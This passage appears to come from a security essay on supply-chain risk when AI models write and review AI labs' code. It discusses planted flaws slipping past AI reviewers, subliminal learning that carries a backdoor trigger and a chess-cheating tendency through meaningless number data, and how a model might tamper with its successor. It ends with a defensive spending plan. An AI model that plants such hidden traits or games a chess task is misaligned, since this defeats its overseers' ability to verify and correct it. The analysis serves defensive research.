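Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figures for other laboratories are harder to compare. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes individual engineers about their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives no share of code, but reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for each working day of human labor. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

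At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before anyone merges them. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. It estimated that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs were accidental, but an attacker would design a flaw to get past a reviewer.

Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, tested AI reviewers on 208 flaws planted in ten real software projects. The reviewers caught 50 to 60 percent when they examined each change separately, but only 16 to 22 percent when they examined a long series of changes together. Most of the systems ran on smaller or older models, so the best current ones may well do better. Even the results for separate review are useful, because an honest reviewer that caught 55 percent of tampering would reduce the illustrative 1 percent risk to about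 0.45 percent.

AI models can also examine binaries, which matters more for Thompson's attack because a tampered compiler leaves the source code clean. In February 2026 the software company Quesma asked AI agents to find backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 49 percent, but Quesma did not consider the approach ready for practical use. In a later version of the ranking, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, another model had overtaken it. Grade 2 and grade 3 attacks have always benefited from how few people can read a binary, an advantage that will shrink if models learn to do it reliably. For closed tools such as NVIDIA's assembler, examining the binary may be the only inspection an outsider can make.

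AI code reviewers raise the same problem of independence. *The End of Code Review* (2026) favors handing review to AI agents, but warns that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write. It recommends several reviewers based on different models. More copies of one model are a poor substitute, partly because a hidden instruction in the code that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, all agreed that the OpenSSL encryption library had a serious flaw. One practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Agents that share a blind spot could just as easily agree that a flawed program is safe.

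### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also influence another model through training data, and reading the data may not reveal it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on what was left. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the teacher's far more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

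The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model, but not, for example, when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the transfer comes from a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student mostly stopped the transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer fails between unrelated models because the way the trait affects the numbers depends on internal features specific to each model.

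In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a backdoor between models, rather than a harmless preference such as a fondness for owls. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none of those with male names. In another experiment, the teacher always tried to cheat at a computer chess game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without this training.

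In several of these experiments, transfer was stronger when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, and not just from the text the teacher generated. A laboratory training one of its own models on another can provide those probabilities, while an outsider who publishes a dataset usually provides only text.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. The transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions preceding the question. In one case, a student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9 percent when there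 were none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent.

The backdoor and chess results don't contradict this, because Dubiński and colleagues trained all their students with LoRA. These results are good evidence that complex behavior can pass through data that looks meaningless, but weak evidence that it would survive the full training of a new model. A shared base model is not always required, however. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified version that worked between different models and survived 11 defenses that filter or rewrite the data.

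### Whether a model could do to its successor what Thompson's compiler did

Malka and colleagues give conditions for self-reproducing tampering that we can use to test the comparison. Someone must use an existing copy of the tool when making the next one, the existing copy must alter the next, and the altered copy must later do the same to its own replacement.

AI laboratories already meet the requirement to use an existing copy, because their models write training code, produce training data and review both. A model can, at least in principle, alter its successor through either the code or the data. Reviewers can read a change to the code, but subliminal learning suggests that they may find nothing legible in the data.

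Nobody has shown the last step, in which the successor passes on the same alteration. Thompson's backdoor worked as well in each new compiler as in the one before, but the traits in these experiments weakened. If the first teacher always followed the French rule and each student followed it 23.5 percent as often as its own teacher, the third student would follow it only about 1 percent of the time. A trait could last longer if it made the model choose data or write code that strengthened it, but none of these experiments tested that. A successor that starts from newly trained weights would also not share a base model with its teacher, which usually blocks the ordinary form of the effect.

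The comparison also fails in less comforting ways. Thompson had to keep his source code clean because people read it. If only AI models read the training code, and they share its author's blind spots, an alteration can remain there unnoticed. It can also arise without anyone planting it. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in present models, meaning behavior contrary to what their developers intend, "could compound as the models build their successors", and that people might be unable to build and verify the tools they'd need to notice it.

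Diverse double-compiling relies on a compiler having a correct output. A new model is supposed to differ from the old one, so comparing hashes cannot reveal whether it differs in the wrong way. A laboratory could borrow part of the idea by producing the same kind of training data with an unrelated model, training a second student on it, and comparing how the two students behave. An ordinary subliminal trait should appear in only one of them. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the trained model as well as the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to audit the model by identifying acquired traits from the change in a student's weights, without needing the data.

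### Where to spend and when to stop

The calculations suggest spending money in roughly this order:

1. Pay for the cheap controls that stop thieves: pinned hashes, a delay before new releases, safe file formats and accounts with few privileges.
2. Limit the damage from anything that gets through. Keep training jobs off the internet and away from passwords, and store old weights where the training servers can't change them. This helps even if every checker lies.
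3. Move the most important existing check to a separate machine, with software from a different source and different administrators. In the illustration, cutting the attacker's control from 80 to 20 percent of cases achieved more than adding five checkers.
4. Have a model from another developer review the code that AI wrote, and confirm important findings with a practical test.
5. Add a second toolchain with separate origins, such as a build from Guix's seed or a rerun on AMD hardware. Choose it late and don't announce the choice.
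6. Negotiate for access to closed compilers and firmware. Few organizations except OC5 targets can justify this or have the bargaining power.

The owner should pay for another check only if someone can name an attack that the earlier checks would miss and the new one would catch, even if the attacker already controlled the earlier ones. The new check is then worth at most the reduction in the probability of a successful attack multiplied by the loss that attack would cause.

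Suppose a backdoored model would cost the fine-tuning company $10 million, and that finding the tampering in time would prevent the whole loss. With the illustrative numbers, the first honest check is worth about $90,000. After one pass from a checker that the attacker may control, a second, independent checker is worth about $15,000, which could well be enough to rent an AMD server for a few days. If the attacker controls the second checker whenever they control the first, the second is worth about $1,800, less than most engineers would charge to set it up.

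For a laboratory that could lose $10 billion, all these figures would be a thousand times larger, so even the weaker second checker would be worth $1.8 million. The laboratory should still buy the independent checker first, because it would be worth $15 million, about eight times as much.
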